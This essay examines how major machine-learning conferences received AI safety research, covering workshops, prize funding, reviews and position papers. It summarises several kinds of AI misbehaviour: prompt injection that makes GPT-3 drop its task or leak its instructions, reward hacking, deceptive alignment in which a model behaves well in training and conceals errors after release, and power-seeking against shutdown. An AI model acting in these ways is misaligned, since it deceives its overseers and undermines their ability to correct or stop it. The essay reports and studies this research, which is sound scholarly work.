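The workshop had six half-hour talks, two poster sessions and a 55-minute panel with the invited speakers. Sharon Li talked about applying models to data unlike their training data, Bo Li about using reasoning to make models trustworthy, and Dorsa Sadigh about robots. David Krueger covered the sources of specification failure, David Bau showed how to edit the knowledge stored in a model, and Sam Bowman gave a talk titled "What's the deal with AI safety?" NeurIPS's *Panel Discussion* (2022) lists Sharon Li, Bo Li and Sadigh as the panel's speakers. Judging by the titles of their talks, all three had spoken about problems that existing systems have.

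The program lists 133 posters, nearly four times the number of papers SafeML accepted in 2019. About 30 have "adversarial" or a related word in the title. No title contains "existential" or "extinction", and the only one with "catastrophic" is about catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old skills as it learns new ones. Other posters cover attacks on energy pricing, the removal of personal data from recommendation systems, agents' side effects and whether two-sided debates help people answer hard reading questions.

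Titles are poor evidence of how papers were framed, because authors could put a risk analysis in an appendix. But they show that the organizers accepted plenty of research that other people would do for reasons unrelated to existential risk. So the total of 133 is no better evidence of motive than the 29 papers at the 2016 reliability workshop.

Two of the best-paper awards show the same breadth. One went to Charlie Griffin, Joar Skalse, Lewis Hammond and Alessandro Abate, according to the University of Oxford's *Best Paper Award at recent NeurIPS Workshop*. They designed measures of an agent's impact on its surroundings, so that the agent could finish its task without side effects. Researchers who study long-term risk have worried about side effects for years, because a very capable agent might cause large ones while doing exactly what someone asked.

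Perez and Ribeiro (2022) won another prize for *Ignore Previous Prompt*. They showed that simple handwritten inputs could make GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, abandon its assigned goal or reveal its instructions. They justified the work by pointing out that companies were already making such models available to customers, and that a malicious user would need little skill. The organizers had advertised their interest in existential risk, but they gave this prize to work on a concrete and immediate problem.

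### The money behind the prizes

The source of the $100,000 is unclear. The most likely source is Open Philanthropy, which recommended a grant of $1,433,000 to the Center for AI Safety. The grant's description is mostly about a fellowship for philosophers, but the grant also supported "prizes for safety-related competitions at the 2022 NeurIPS conference". Good Ventures, the foundation that funds many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends, dates the award to February 2023, two months after the workshop (*Center for AI Safety*, 2023).

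The description doesn't name the workshop, and the word "competition" better fits another of the center's events at the same conference, the Trojan Detection Challenge. Teams in that challenge tried to find hidden triggers in neural networks for a share of $50,000. The workshop's prize money could also have come from a separate grant of $5,160,000, which Good Ventures describes as general support for a center that aims to reduce catastrophic and existential risks. Hendrycks held an Open Philanthropy fellowship when he wrote the guide. Open Philanthropy therefore supported both the workshop's lead organizer and his organization, whether or not it paid for the workshop's prizes.

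The computer scientist Timnit Gebru attacked this kind of funding in an essay for Wired in November 2022, days before the conference opened its final week of workshops. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*, she argued that wealthy donors had used their money to shape the priorities of AI research. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and Open Philanthropy has close ties to it. Sam Bankman-Fried was one of the movement's largest donors, and his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, had just gone bankrupt. Gebru also objected that the donors' priorities harmed marginalized people. This objection is part of a wider dispute about whether attention to future harms displaces attention to present ones.

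The center was open about wanting to change the field. Oliver Z, recruiting staff for it, described its mission as "to promote safety and x-risk in the broader ML community". The center hoped that most machine learning researchers would learn the arguments about AI risk and that a significant proportion would work on relevant problems. Its methods included workshops and competitions. Gebru and the center thus agreed that money was meant to influence what researchers worked on, but disagreed about whether that influence was good for the field.

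Excluding a competition run by FTX's charitable fund, the newsletter issue advertised five sets of prizes worth $1,125,000 in all. Only $50,000 of this, offered by the workshop, depended on what authors wrote about the purpose of their research. Entrants could win the workshop's best-paper awards and the other contests by solving a technical problem, without stating a view on existential risk. Those other contests included $625,000 for forecasting world events and $250,000 for finding tasks on which larger language models do worse.

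The charge that money bought the framing is literally correct for that $50,000. Whether it bought anything misleading depends partly on whether a skeptic could have won. Under the rules in the organizers' announcement, a paper that engaged closely with the arguments and found them weak might have qualified. The newsletter referred to how a paper relates to the *reduction* of such risks, which leaves less room for a skeptical entry. By contrast, the FTX fund invited entrants to challenge its assumptions about the future of AI and said it wanted "intense external scrutiny".

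It is also unclear how many authors would have written the analysis without the prize. Many entrants were probably already concerned about existential risk, and the prize may simply have encouraged them to state reasons they usually left out. Others may have added a page in the hope of winning. One could roughly tell the two groups apart by checking whether authors kept the analysis when they later submitted the same paper to a conference's main track.

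### Later workshops and private meetings

The later workshops closest to existential risk had broader titles. NeurIPS hosted one on socially responsible language modelling research in 2023 and 2024, and its organizers included safety and alignment alongside bias, privacy and social inequality. At ICML in 2024, a workshop on the next generation of AI safety had five themes, which were dangerous capabilities, AI agents, models that handle several kinds of media, personalized systems and sensitive applications. ICML hosted a workshop on technical AI governance in 2025 to give policymakers the technical knowledge they need to carry out their plans.

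The organizers of these workshops wrote in their summaries about risks and harms rather than extinction. Dangerous capabilities, which include helping someone build a weapon, come closest to existential risk, but a weapon can kill many people without threatening humanity. As in 2016, researchers could submit work with or without an existential motive.

Funders also continued to use plainer titles. Open Philanthropy gave $30,000 for prizes at a NeurIPS 2024 competition on the safety of language models and agents. It filed the grant under potential risks from advanced AI, but nothing in the competition's name suggested a concern beyond existing products.

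In 2022, the conference included an official meetup for people interested in AI safety, listed as a "social" (NeurIPS, 2022). David Krueger, Orpheus Lummis and Joshua Clymer hosted it in a room at the venue and suggested topics such as trust in advanced AI systems and concrete threat models. Like the 2015 symposium, it was on the program but involved no paper review.

Lummis also co-organized a private unconference that year, where the participants largely set the agenda. The Center for AI Safety was a partner, and an individual donor paid for the event. Earlier editions took place in 2018 and 2019. The suggested reading included Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which is about how a machine much smarter than people could destroy humanity. The hosts did not have to persuade any workshop chairs, so they could be as direct as they liked.

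Private meetings are easy to confuse with official ones because some have "workshop" in their names. The nonprofit FAR.AI held an "Alignment Workshop" in New Orleans in December 2023 and another in Vienna in July 2024, while NeurIPS and ICML were meeting in those cities. FAR.AI chose the speakers and guests. High attendance at such an event is a sign of interest among people who travel to these conferences, but the conference organisers had no part in accepting the event.

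## How did reviewers treat technical papers with a long-term motive?

Reviewers in the main track do not have to share an author's concern about advanced AI. In the public reviews of six technical papers from NIPS and NeurIPS between 2016 and 2020, reviewers wrote mostly about proofs, notation, experiments and novelty. Many called the problem important, but few discussed why the authors had chosen it. The clearest exception is a theoretical paper from 2020, where one reviewer defended long-term safety as a subject for the conference.

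### Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives its long-term motive in a single sentence. It says that giving machines the right values has "long-term implications for the future of AI and its relationship to humanity", and cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The same sentence mentions short-term usefulness, and the next one names self-driving cars and personal assistants. The long-term motive is a passing mention, since the paper's mathematics would be the same without it.

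In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a robot watches a person and works out their goal, assuming the person is doing the task as well as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead modeled a game played by the person and the robot. The reward depends on θ, a number or set of numbers that describes what the person wants. The person knows θ, but the robot starts out knowing only how probable each possible value is. At every step, both players see the state of the world, act, and observe what the other did. Both then receive the same reward, which is the person's, so the robot does better if it learns what the person wants, and the person does better by teaching it.

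In the paper's example, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She goes first and can make two items, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1.00, so if she ignored the robot she would make two staples. The robot would conclude that she likes staples and make 90, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's, so an expert doing the task perfectly is not always the best teacher.

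Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that the game reduces to a problem with a single decision-maker, which is much easier to solve. They tested an approximate teaching method on a grid, where a simulated person steered the robot before it acted alone. Across 500 randomly chosen goals, robots taught this way did better than robots that had watched an expert.

The table summarizes the NeurIPS reviews of *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). All four reviewers said they had read the whole paper and understood it reasonably well.

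| Reviewer | Praise | Doubts and requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Novel, and useful where a learner can interact with its teacher | Test the model on real data; say whether the teaching result depends on the two players having different abilities |
| 2 | Generally clear, with a unifying framework and a useful insight | Make the proofs and explanations more rigorous; say whether the results arose because the person gave only one demonstration |
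| 3 | A novel model that could have practical impact; thorough on earlier work | Give an example well before page 6; describe real situations that fit the model; explain the reference to King Midas |
| 4 | An interesting problem, well written | Correct or clarify the proofs of two theorems; explain what kind of cooperation the model assumes |

None of the four reviewers mentioned long-term risk. The third came closest, with the request about King Midas, whose wish that everything he touched would turn to gold was the paper's example of a badly chosen goal. This reviewer thought the paper's value depended on how realistic and important the model was, and wanted more explanation of why it mattered. The sentence about humanity was evidently not enough explanation. But the reviewer asked for real-world scenarios in general, so a good example about a household robot might have met the request.

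### Five more accepted papers

The other five papers also present an algorithm or a theorem, and each has at least one author known for work on long-term safety. The six are not a representative sample. They come from one conference, NeurIPS (formerly NIPS), and a few researchers wrote several of them. None is later than 2020, so none is about deception by recent language models. The sample is also small, given that ICLR (2026) counted 76,139 reviews for a single year's conference. All six papers were accepted, and NeurIPS kept the reviews of rejected papers private in those years.

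Two of the papers are about learning what people want. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained agents on people's choices between pairs of short clips. The agents learned Atari games and simulated robot movements from feedback on about 0.1% of their interactions with the environment. The abstract gives a practical motive: people need a way to communicate complex goals to sophisticated systems. The authors included Shane Legg, who had called for early safety research at the 2015 symposium, and Dario Amodei.

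*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) treats the reward function a designer writes as a clue to what the designer wants. A designer who pictured only clean roads might write a reward that makes a car drive too fast in snow. With the paper's method, the car infers which goals could have led the designer to write that reward for clean roads. It then plans cautiously in snow, where those goals may call for different behavior. The paper presents the method as a way to reduce side effects and reward hacking.

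In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Simon Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell modeled an agent whose reward covers only some of the features of the world that a person cares about. Because resources are limited, the agent can earn more reward by using up whatever the reward leaves out. For instance, an agent rewarded only for a factory's output could gain by wearing out the machines. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, under certain conditions, the outcome becomes arbitrarily bad for the person. They also analyzed remedies, such as limiting the agent's impact or having it move slowly enough for a person to intervene and correct it.

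The last two papers, both from 2020, are about preventing side effects. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Alexander Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and a colleague penalized an agent for actions that changed its ability to pursue some other goal, compared with doing nothing. They tested this penalty in SafeLife, a set of tasks on a grid of cells that live, die and spread according to fixed rules. Turner and Ratzlaff, posting as TurnTrout and nealeratzlaff (2020) on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, announced that NeurIPS had chosen the paper for a spotlight presentation. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues had the related idea that an agent should consider the tasks people might give it later. For example, an agent that smashes a vase to cross a room faster could not complete a later task that involved the vase.

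| Paper | Stated motive | Public scores | Decision | Main objections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) | Aligning a robot's values with people's; one sentence on humanity's future | None | Accepted | No real data; unclear or faulty proofs; shallow theory |
| *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) | Communicating complex goals | None | Accepted | Too close to earlier work; one result unexplained |
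| *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) | Preventing side effects and reward hacking | None; one reviewer updated theirs | Accepted as an oral presentation | Confusing notation; "reward hacking" undefined; toy problems |
| *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) | Understanding the cost of incomplete goals | One reviewer went up to 7 | Accepted | Unclear relevance to current systems; conditions hard to follow; a "philosophical" concern |
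| *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) | Preventing harm that a reward fails to mention | One reviewer went from 7 to 8; another also went up | Accepted as a spotlight | Unclear theory; missing experimental details; limited novelty |
| *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) | Preventing unnecessary changes to the environment | None | Accepted | Grid worlds only; confusing notation |

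The scores from 2020 are on a ten-point scale, unlike the six-point scale NeurIPS uses now.

### Objections any paper might meet

Several reviewers wanted more realistic tests. NeurIPS's first reviewer of *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) accepted the toy problems as illustrations but wanted to see a real problem, with a person supplying the reward. According to NeurIPS's meta-review of *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), some reviewers initially worried that Krakovna and colleagues had tested their method only on grids, and objected that it needed very simple rewards and a deterministic world, where the same action always has the same result. The authors' reply satisfied these reviewers.

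Reviewers disagreed about what counts as a toy task. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) tested its method in SafeLife, which is also a grid, but the first NeurIPS reviewer praised its strong results on a "non-toy task". The third thought the method might be hard to use in more realistic settings, where an agent may have no clear way to do nothing and long periods of random exploration may be impractical. On one task, the new agent caused 46% of the side effects of a standard one, and the fourth reviewer asked what that would mean in practice.

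Researchers with a long-term motive are especially vulnerable to this complaint because they can't run experiments on systems that don't exist yet. But these reviewers asked about practical tasks and more realistic environments, not about superintelligence. A robotics paper with the same experiments would probably have received the same requests.

Unclear definitions caused the most trouble for *Inverse Reward Design*. The car in the example has to work backward from the reward the designer wrote to the one the designer wanted. It does this with Bayes' rule:

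P(wanted | written) = P(written | wanted) × P(wanted) / P(written)

The second reviewer complained that the paper did not discuss P(wanted), the car's belief before it considers the written reward. The reviewer also found the description of the denominator very strange, and feared "substantial confusion here at the core idea of the whole paper". The reviewer thought the experiments were probably right and the problem might only be in the notation. After the authors replied, the reviewer understood the section much better and updated the score.

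The third reviewer could not find a definition of reward hacking and could not tell from a picture of a race what the agent had done wrong. The reviewer suggested showing a car that collects a high reward by cutting corners or driving over people. Hadfield-Menell and the other organizers of that year's alignment workshop had explained the term only briefly, but this main-track reviewer needed a fuller explanation. The reviewer called the problem interesting and relevant to the real world, though an author could mistake such a request for doubt about the research agenda.

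The third NeurIPS reviewer of *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) could not tell what Turner and colleagues meant by a "small" penalty. One theorem seemed to treat anything up to 1 as small, but in the general case the upper limit was 1/(1 − γ), where γ is a number below 1 that sets how much the agent values future rewards. If γ is above 0.95, that limit is more than 20. The second and fifth reviewers also saw little value in the theory. In the meta-review, the area chair relayed a suggestion to drop the theory and use the space for the experiments and related work, and recommended acceptance.

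Other reviewers thought authors had claimed more than their evidence supported. The fourth reviewer of the 2016 paper pointed to a statement in the proof of its first theorem that contradicted one of its definitions. The second reviewer of the side-effects paper noticed that the side-effect score was near zero in one chart but visibly higher in another, apparently for the same settings. The reviewer wanted the authors to verify and explain the result.

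In some tests for *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues had a program take the place of the human judge and compare clips by their true scores. Agents trained on these comparisons sometimes did better than agents trained directly on the true scores. The third NeurIPS reviewer argued that this should not happen, because the comparisons were derived from the scores. Christiano and colleagues had explained that the learned reward was smoother, but the reviewer was not satisfied. All these disputes were about theorems and measurements rather than predictions of what advanced AI would do.

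Some reviewers also objected to a lack of novelty, a complaint that has no special connection to long-term research. Christiano and colleagues' second reviewer called their method a trivial extension of earlier work. The third wrote, more politely, that the main contribution was to scale up an existing approach with deep learning. The first reviewer disagreed with both and recommended acceptance because the problem was important and the results were promising.

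The side-effects paper divided its reviewers in the same way. The fifth reviewer thought Turner and colleagues had simply applied a known penalty to another environment. The first found it "ground-breaking" that the penalty worked there, and the third was pleased because earlier researchers had worried that such penalties would not scale. A reviewer who already cares about a safety problem has more reason to value a known method that finally works on a harder task. How much reviewers sympathize with the motive may therefore affect how novel they find a paper, even if they don't mention it in their reviews. But reviewers in every field disagree about whether scaling up a method is a contribution, so the reviews aren't enough to show that this happened here.

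### Objections to the motive

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) is the only case where the public record includes an argument about long-term work as such. The first NeurIPS reviewer recognized the ideas from Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*, which is about keeping control of advanced AI, and called the topic important. Another reviewer mainly wanted a simpler version of the model, with linear utility for the person and a convex constraint on resources. The authors agreed to present one, and the reviewer raised the score to 7.

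That reviewer also welcomed the idea of adding examples from near-term safety, but did not want to make them a condition of acceptance. In the review NeurIPS published, the reviewer explained that "long-term safety work should be publishable in Neurips too". The reviewer seems to have been answering someone who had asked for present-day examples, and apparently did not think everyone took the point for granted.

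In the NeurIPS meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), the area chair listed three concerns. One was whether the results applied to "current real world settings". Another was that the conditions and results were hard to follow, which the authors had offered to fix. The third was "a more philosophical one", which the area chair did not explain. It could have been about the long-term motive or something else, such as whether a list of features can represent what a person wants.

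In these six cases, the concern about current settings comes closest to an objection to speculative motivation. It is still ambiguous, because a reviewer could raise the same concern about a theorem on auctions or network traffic, and much theoretical work at NeurIPS has no immediate application. The other reviewer's remark connects the concern to the motive by framing the matter as a choice between near-term examples and long-term work.

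In the meta-review NeurIPS published, the area chair concluded that the paper's technical and philosophical contributions outweighed the concern about its relevance to current systems. The area chair wanted more theory papers that provoke discussion by "formalizing accepted lore", which suggests that the basic claim about incomplete goals was already familiar. On this reasoning, a weaker theorem with the same motive might not have made up for the doubtful relevance.

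None of the quoted objections was that a paper didn't suit the conference. The second reviewer of *Inverse Reward Design* called its subject "highly relevant" for the NIPS audience. Two reviewers of the paper by Turner and colleagues wrote that side effects or the control of AI were relevant to the NeurIPS community.

Reviewers seldom objected to the motive, perhaps because they had no problem with it or because they saw too little of it. The second reason is at least part of the explanation, since most of these authors explained their work with ordinary examples. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote about snowy roads, and Turner and colleagues described a factory robot that should not spill paint or injure workers.

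David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and colleagues took the same approach in their SafeML workshop paper on systems that change the situations they face, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*. Its abstract begins with content recommendation, where a system that chooses what people see can change their preferences or drive them away, which alters the data it will receive later. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) kept that opening, which a reader could accept without any opinion about future AI.

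*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco di Langosco, Koch et al., 2022), which ICML accepted in 2022, makes a more explicit argument about danger. It studied agents that stay competent in unfamiliar situations but pursue the wrong goal. Such an agent might still avoid every obstacle while heading for the wrong place. The paper argued that this may be worse than ordinary failure, because a competent agent can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad states, whereas an incompetent agent only causes accidents. An earlier version, Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey's *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, claimed to give the first explicit demonstrations of this kind of failure.

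In 2022, ICML accepted a paper that presented both an experiment and a reason to fear more capable agents. The conference kept its reviews private that year, so outsiders don't know whether any reviewer objected to the argument about danger.

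## What happened to papers that argued for the risk itself?

Reviewers have less evidence to assess when a paper mainly argues that a danger exists than when it also reports an experiment, as the goal misgeneralization paper did. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) argued that the usual way of training AI models could produce systems that deceive people and take power from them. ICML rejected the paper in 2023, and ICLR published a revised version in 2024. The authors posted other versions online along the way, so readers can see much of what they changed.

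### From ordinary training to loss of control

Richard Ngo of OpenAI, Lawrence Chan of UC Berkeley and Sören Mindermann of Oxford thought earlier arguments for the danger had a weakness. Most were about AI in the abstract, and the few that discussed deep learning, the technique behind current AI, did so informally and cited little of its research literature. The three wanted to know whether the argument still worked for the kind of system that companies train.

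In the version ICLR published, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) imagine a developer building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that performs at or above human level on a wide range of cognitive tasks. The developer first trains a large neural network on a huge amount of data, such as text. People then judge the network's behavior on many computer-based tasks, and the developer trains it further to behave in ways they rate highly. This second stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developed from the 2017 experiments with Atari games and pairs of clips. OpenAI used both stages to train ChatGPT.

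The argument starts with reward hacking, which researchers had already seen in simple systems. In one case, people were training a system to grab a ball with a claw, and it learned to put the claw between the camera and the ball. This looked like grabbing, so they rewarded it. A more capable system might also know that it is in training, what its supervisors hope to see and which mistakes they tend to miss. Ngo and colleagues call this situational awareness. A system with this awareness could behave well most of the time and cheat only where it predicts that nobody will notice. If supervisors punished the cheating they caught, they would also be teaching the system which kinds they miss.

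Next come the system's goals. In a toy experiment, an agent needed one key for every box it opened. During training there were more boxes than keys, so picking up keys was always worthwhile. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went on skillfully collecting keys, most of which were now useless for opening boxes. Ngo and colleagues expect capable systems to learn goals that apply far beyond the situations in their training. As a small sign of this, they mention InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that learned to follow instructions in English and then also followed them in French. They give three reasons why such goals could be the wrong ones:

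- Supervisors may make the same mistake again and again. If they hold false beliefs, a system earns more by being convincing than by being truthful.
- The system may come to aim at the reward itself, for example at the number that a supervisor records.
- Some things, such as acquiring resources, help with so many tasks that the system may learn to want them for their own sake.

The third part of the argument is about power. A system with almost any goal has a reason to stay in operation and gather resources, or, in Stuart Russell's phrase, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". Ngo and colleagues cite a theorem by Alexander Turner and others that makes this idea precise. Turner's group defined the power of a situation *s* as an average:

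Power(*s*) = average of V(*s*, R) over many possible reward functions R

Here V(*s*, R) is the value of situation *s* to an agent with reward function R. A situation that leaves many options open has high power because it is a good starting point for many different goals. Turner's group proved that the best strategy for a randomly chosen reward function tends to lead to high-power situations.

A system with far-reaching goals and situational awareness would also have a reason to hide those goals during training. Suppose developers reward a system for admitting its errors, but concealing them would serve its goal better. A system that considers only the present moment would conceal errors until training changed it to admit them. One that plans ahead would admit its errors throughout training, which would leave its goal unchanged, and start concealing them after release. The two would look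 the same at the end of training. Ngo and colleagues call the second system's behavior deceptive alignment, and point out that behaving well in training would also encourage people to trust the system and run more copies of it.

Ngo and colleagues conclude that such systems would gain power at humanity's expense. Some kinds of power, such as military power, are zero-sum, and people would probably try to switch the systems off, so the systems would have a reason to stop them. The researchers consider this an "unacceptable risk" even though nobody can predict exactly what the systems would do.

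Each part of the argument depends on the earlier ones. For example, a system with only narrow, short-term goals would gain little by deceiving its trainers, however well it understood them. A reviewer could therefore accept every experiment in the paper and still reject its conclusion, and nobody could settle the disagreement by checking a proof.

### ICML's decision

Ngo explained the rejection in a Twitter post, quoted in *Richard Ngo submits rationalist mythology as ICML conference paper, whines on twitter*, a thread on a forum that exists to mock people like him. According to this quotation, the authors heard that ICML allowed position papers but that their main concerns were too "speculative", and that the paper was "unpublishable" without more "objectively established technical work". The thread's own theories about the rejection have no value as evidence, but the quotation provides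 a second-hand record of the authors' side.

The one other account is also second-hand. *Alignment, Goals, and The Gut-Head Gap*, an online essay about the paper, reports that the reviewers liked it and that the chair vetoed it as "too speculative". Both accounts give the same reason, but only the essay distinguishes the reviewers' view from the chair's. If the essay is right, the people who read the paper most closely were willing to publish it, and the objection came from one senior person. Outsiders can't check, because ICML's reviews from that year are private.

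The demand for "objectively established" work probably came from ICML's own criteria, which the forum thread also quotes. Results were to be judged by how far authors had objectively established them "and/or their potential for scientific and technological impact". Read literally, this allowed a paper to qualify by its potential impact alone, but whoever wrote the decision seems to have treated objective establishment as a requirement.

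Ngo and colleagues had seen the objection coming. In the version they posted in February 2023, they wrote that readers might find their approach "too speculative to be productive", and offered several replies:

- Engineers understand the principles that keep dams and bridges safe, but nobody understands neural networks that well, so people have to rely more on informal reasoning.
- Energy, evolutionary fitness and computation were all informal ideas before scientists made them precise.
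- Larger networks had already shown abilities that smaller ones lacked, so other new properties might appear too.
- People might have little time to prepare between the first human-level systems and much more capable ones.

ICML may have received a slightly different text. If it contained this passage, the chair rejected the paper even though the authors had responded to the problem.

The essayist thought that the paper by Ngo and colleagues deserved serious academic discussion but wasn't convinced by it. Its evidence on reward hacking and situational awareness seemed sound, but its weak point was the claim that AI systems would develop goals broad enough to threaten civilization. Ngo and colleagues had supported this claim by comparing AI systems to humans, who evolved to seek the approval of a few neighbors and now sometimes seek it from millions of strangers. The essayist replied that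 this was a single, ambiguous example, and that AI systems might instead run companies much as human managers do, making plans and forecasts without wanting to control everything.

The essayist also questioned whether having goals leads to seeking power. A good father needs some money for his children, but he doesn't want unlimited amounts of it. The same doubt applies to Turner's theorem, which is about randomly chosen reward functions. Developers don't choose goals at random, so the theorem alone can't show that the systems they train will seek power.

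To make the argument easier to judge, the essayist wrote a concrete story of how the world would get from useful AI products to disaster. In the story, companies gradually hand over decisions to slightly misaligned systems until people can no longer take those decisions back. The essayist admitted that anyone who found the original paper too speculative would probably like this story even less. Authors in this position have to choose whether to include details that would let readers test the argument but would also make it look more like fiction.

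### Three versions of the paper

The table compares the February 2023 version with one from September 2023 and the one ICLR published.

| | February 2023 | September 2023 | ICLR 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the abstract | AGI may surpass people within decades | AGI may surpass people within decades | AI already matches or beats people in some narrow domains |
| End of the abstract | Misaligned AGIs might "irreversibly undermine human control"; possible research | The same | AGIs would be hard to align and might only appear aligned |
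| "Position paper" | In the introduction | In the introduction | In the abstract and introduction |
| Reply to worries about speculation | Long, with comparisons to bridges and the history of science | Shorter; calls for caution first | Shorter still, with a note that the paper mainly analyzes existing findings |
| Tests of situational awareness | Other researchers' inconclusive results | GPT-4 scores 85% on the same questions | The same result |
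| Research directions | Main text | Main text | Appendix |

The most important new evidence came from OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023. Other researchers had written questions that test whether a language model knows facts about itself, such as how its developers built and trained it. Earlier results were inconclusive, but Ngo and colleagues found that GPT-4 answered 85% of them correctly. The ICLR version also describes a test in which they showed GPT-4 news articles and asked whether each could have been in its training data. GPT-4 was right every time, and it could still pick out the newer articles when they removed all explicit dates.

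These results support the part of the argument about situational awareness, because a system has to recognize that its circumstances have changed before it can behave differently after release. They don't show that GPT-4 has hidden goals or would use its knowledge to deceive anyone. Ngo and colleagues also point out that they tested only whether GPT-4 recognizes text from outside its training data, which is easier than recognizing the end of training. The essayist had already accepted that models were becoming aware of their situation, and the new tests added little evidence for the disputed claim about broad goals.

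The authors did make that claim more precise. In both 2023 versions, a system has goals if it consistently chooses actions by predicting whether they will lead to outcomes it favors. In the ICLR version, it must meet three conditions: it represents possible outcomes internally, it represents which plans would lead to which outcomes, and it consistently uses both to bring about the outcomes it favors. Researchers can look for each of these inside a network. For example, in a network that played Capture the Flag, they had found individual neurons that became active when an opponent took the flag, which is evidence for the first condition but not for the other two.

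The ICLR abstract no longer included the sentence about losing control of the world, and it introduced the subject as "the technical difficulty of fine-tuning hypothetical AGI systems". In the paper itself, the authors still mention arguments that misaligned AGI could threaten civilization, predict that such systems would disempower people, and explore in an appendix how they might do it. ICLR therefore published a paper with the risk as its thesis, though the more technical abstract could have affected which reviewers bid on it.

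It is unclear how much of this revision took place before ICLR's reviewers saw the paper. Ngo and colleagues submitted it in 2023, but the published text cites work from 2024, so they made at least some changes after submission. The note about analyzing existing findings begins "As a note for this reviewed manuscript" and describes such analysis as typical of ICLR position papers. It reads like an answer to a reviewer who had asked what was new, but it could equally be an attempt to prevent the objection that had led ICML to reject the paper.

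ICLR's decision shows that a major conference could accept this argument in its main track, without a separate track for position papers. If ICML's chair meant that no conference could publish the paper without new technical results, ICLR's acceptance soon contradicted that, though the authors had added some modest tests by then. The two decisions don't show that the milder abstract made the difference, because the conference, the reviewers and the evidence had also changed, and GPT-4 had made some of the paper's predictions easier to believe. A different chair at ICML might have accepted the original. This is also only one paper, and a paper that ICML rejected and nobody accepted later would be much harder to find.

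### Tracks for position papers

ICML opened a separate track for position papers in 2024, and NeurIPS did so in 2025. Authors like Ngo no longer had to compete directly with people who had a new theorem or algorithm. Yang and colleagues quote the NeurIPS track's stated purpose of publishing papers that "shape future scholarly dialogue" by "advancing a new perspective, idea, or research direction". Reviewers judge a paper's novelty, rigor and significance, so a lack of new experiments is not enough reason to reject it.

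A reviewer can still object to speculation under the heading of rigor. Yang and colleagues complain that the track's call for papers doesn't say what rigor means for a paper that proposes a new direction. A reviewer can check a claim that a benchmark is faulty, but to judge a claim that the field should prioritize a new problem, the reviewer has to guess how research will develop over many years and then defend the guess in writing. Yang and colleagues suspect that busy reviewers prefer the first kind of claim and that authors respond by submitting more of it. They add that a paper calling for a new direction can look like speculation to a hiring committee, a particular risk for junior researchers. They present these as possible explanations and did not test them.

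They propose separate questions for papers about new directions. Reviewers would ask whether a paper describes the direction well enough for others to pursue it, whether the direction is already a mainstream topic, and what evidence would support or undermine the position. The paper by Ngo and colleagues would do fairly well on the first question, since it has an appendix of research directions. The last question is harder because the authors would need to name evidence that could appear before a catastrophe. For example, they might say they would be less worried if much more capable models understood their training thoroughly and still never exploited flaws in it.

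The 2026 call for position papers requires authors to explain in writing why their submission suits the track. Yang and colleagues want the submission form to include two more items, the main type of claim the paper makes and one sentence naming an observation or experiment that would undermine that claim. Only one of the 191 position papers they examined from 2025 contained such a sentence.

### Gradual disempowerment

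*Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, appeared in ICML's 2025 position track. They had posted the argument online that January as *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which mentioned existential risks in its subtitle. The blunter ICML title follows the track's custom of stating a claim in the title, as in "Deep learning is not so mysterious or different". Still, every reader of the program would see the phrase "existential risk", whereas Ngo and colleagues had taken even "human control" out of their abstract.

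Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario in which no AI system has to deceive its makers or seize power. They start from the idea that institutions serve people partly because they need people. A government that depends on its citizens' work and taxes, for example, has a reason to keep them reasonably healthy and content, even where elections work badly. Kulveit and colleagues call this effect implicit alignment. It exists alongside explicit controls, such as voting, that people use to steer institutions deliberately.

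AI can weaken people's influence over institutions by taking over human work and thinking. A company that replaces one department with AI does no great harm. But if companies, governments and cultural institutions all keep making such replacements, each for ordinary commercial or practical reasons, they come to need people less. People also lose the means to object, since they have less money to spend and understand less of what the institutions do. Earlier researchers had studied such effects in particular parts of society. Kulveit and colleagues extended the argument to society as a whole, and concluded that the loss of influence could end in an existential catastrophe without any single breakthrough in AI. They recommended limiting the growth of AI's influence and finding ways to strengthen human influence.

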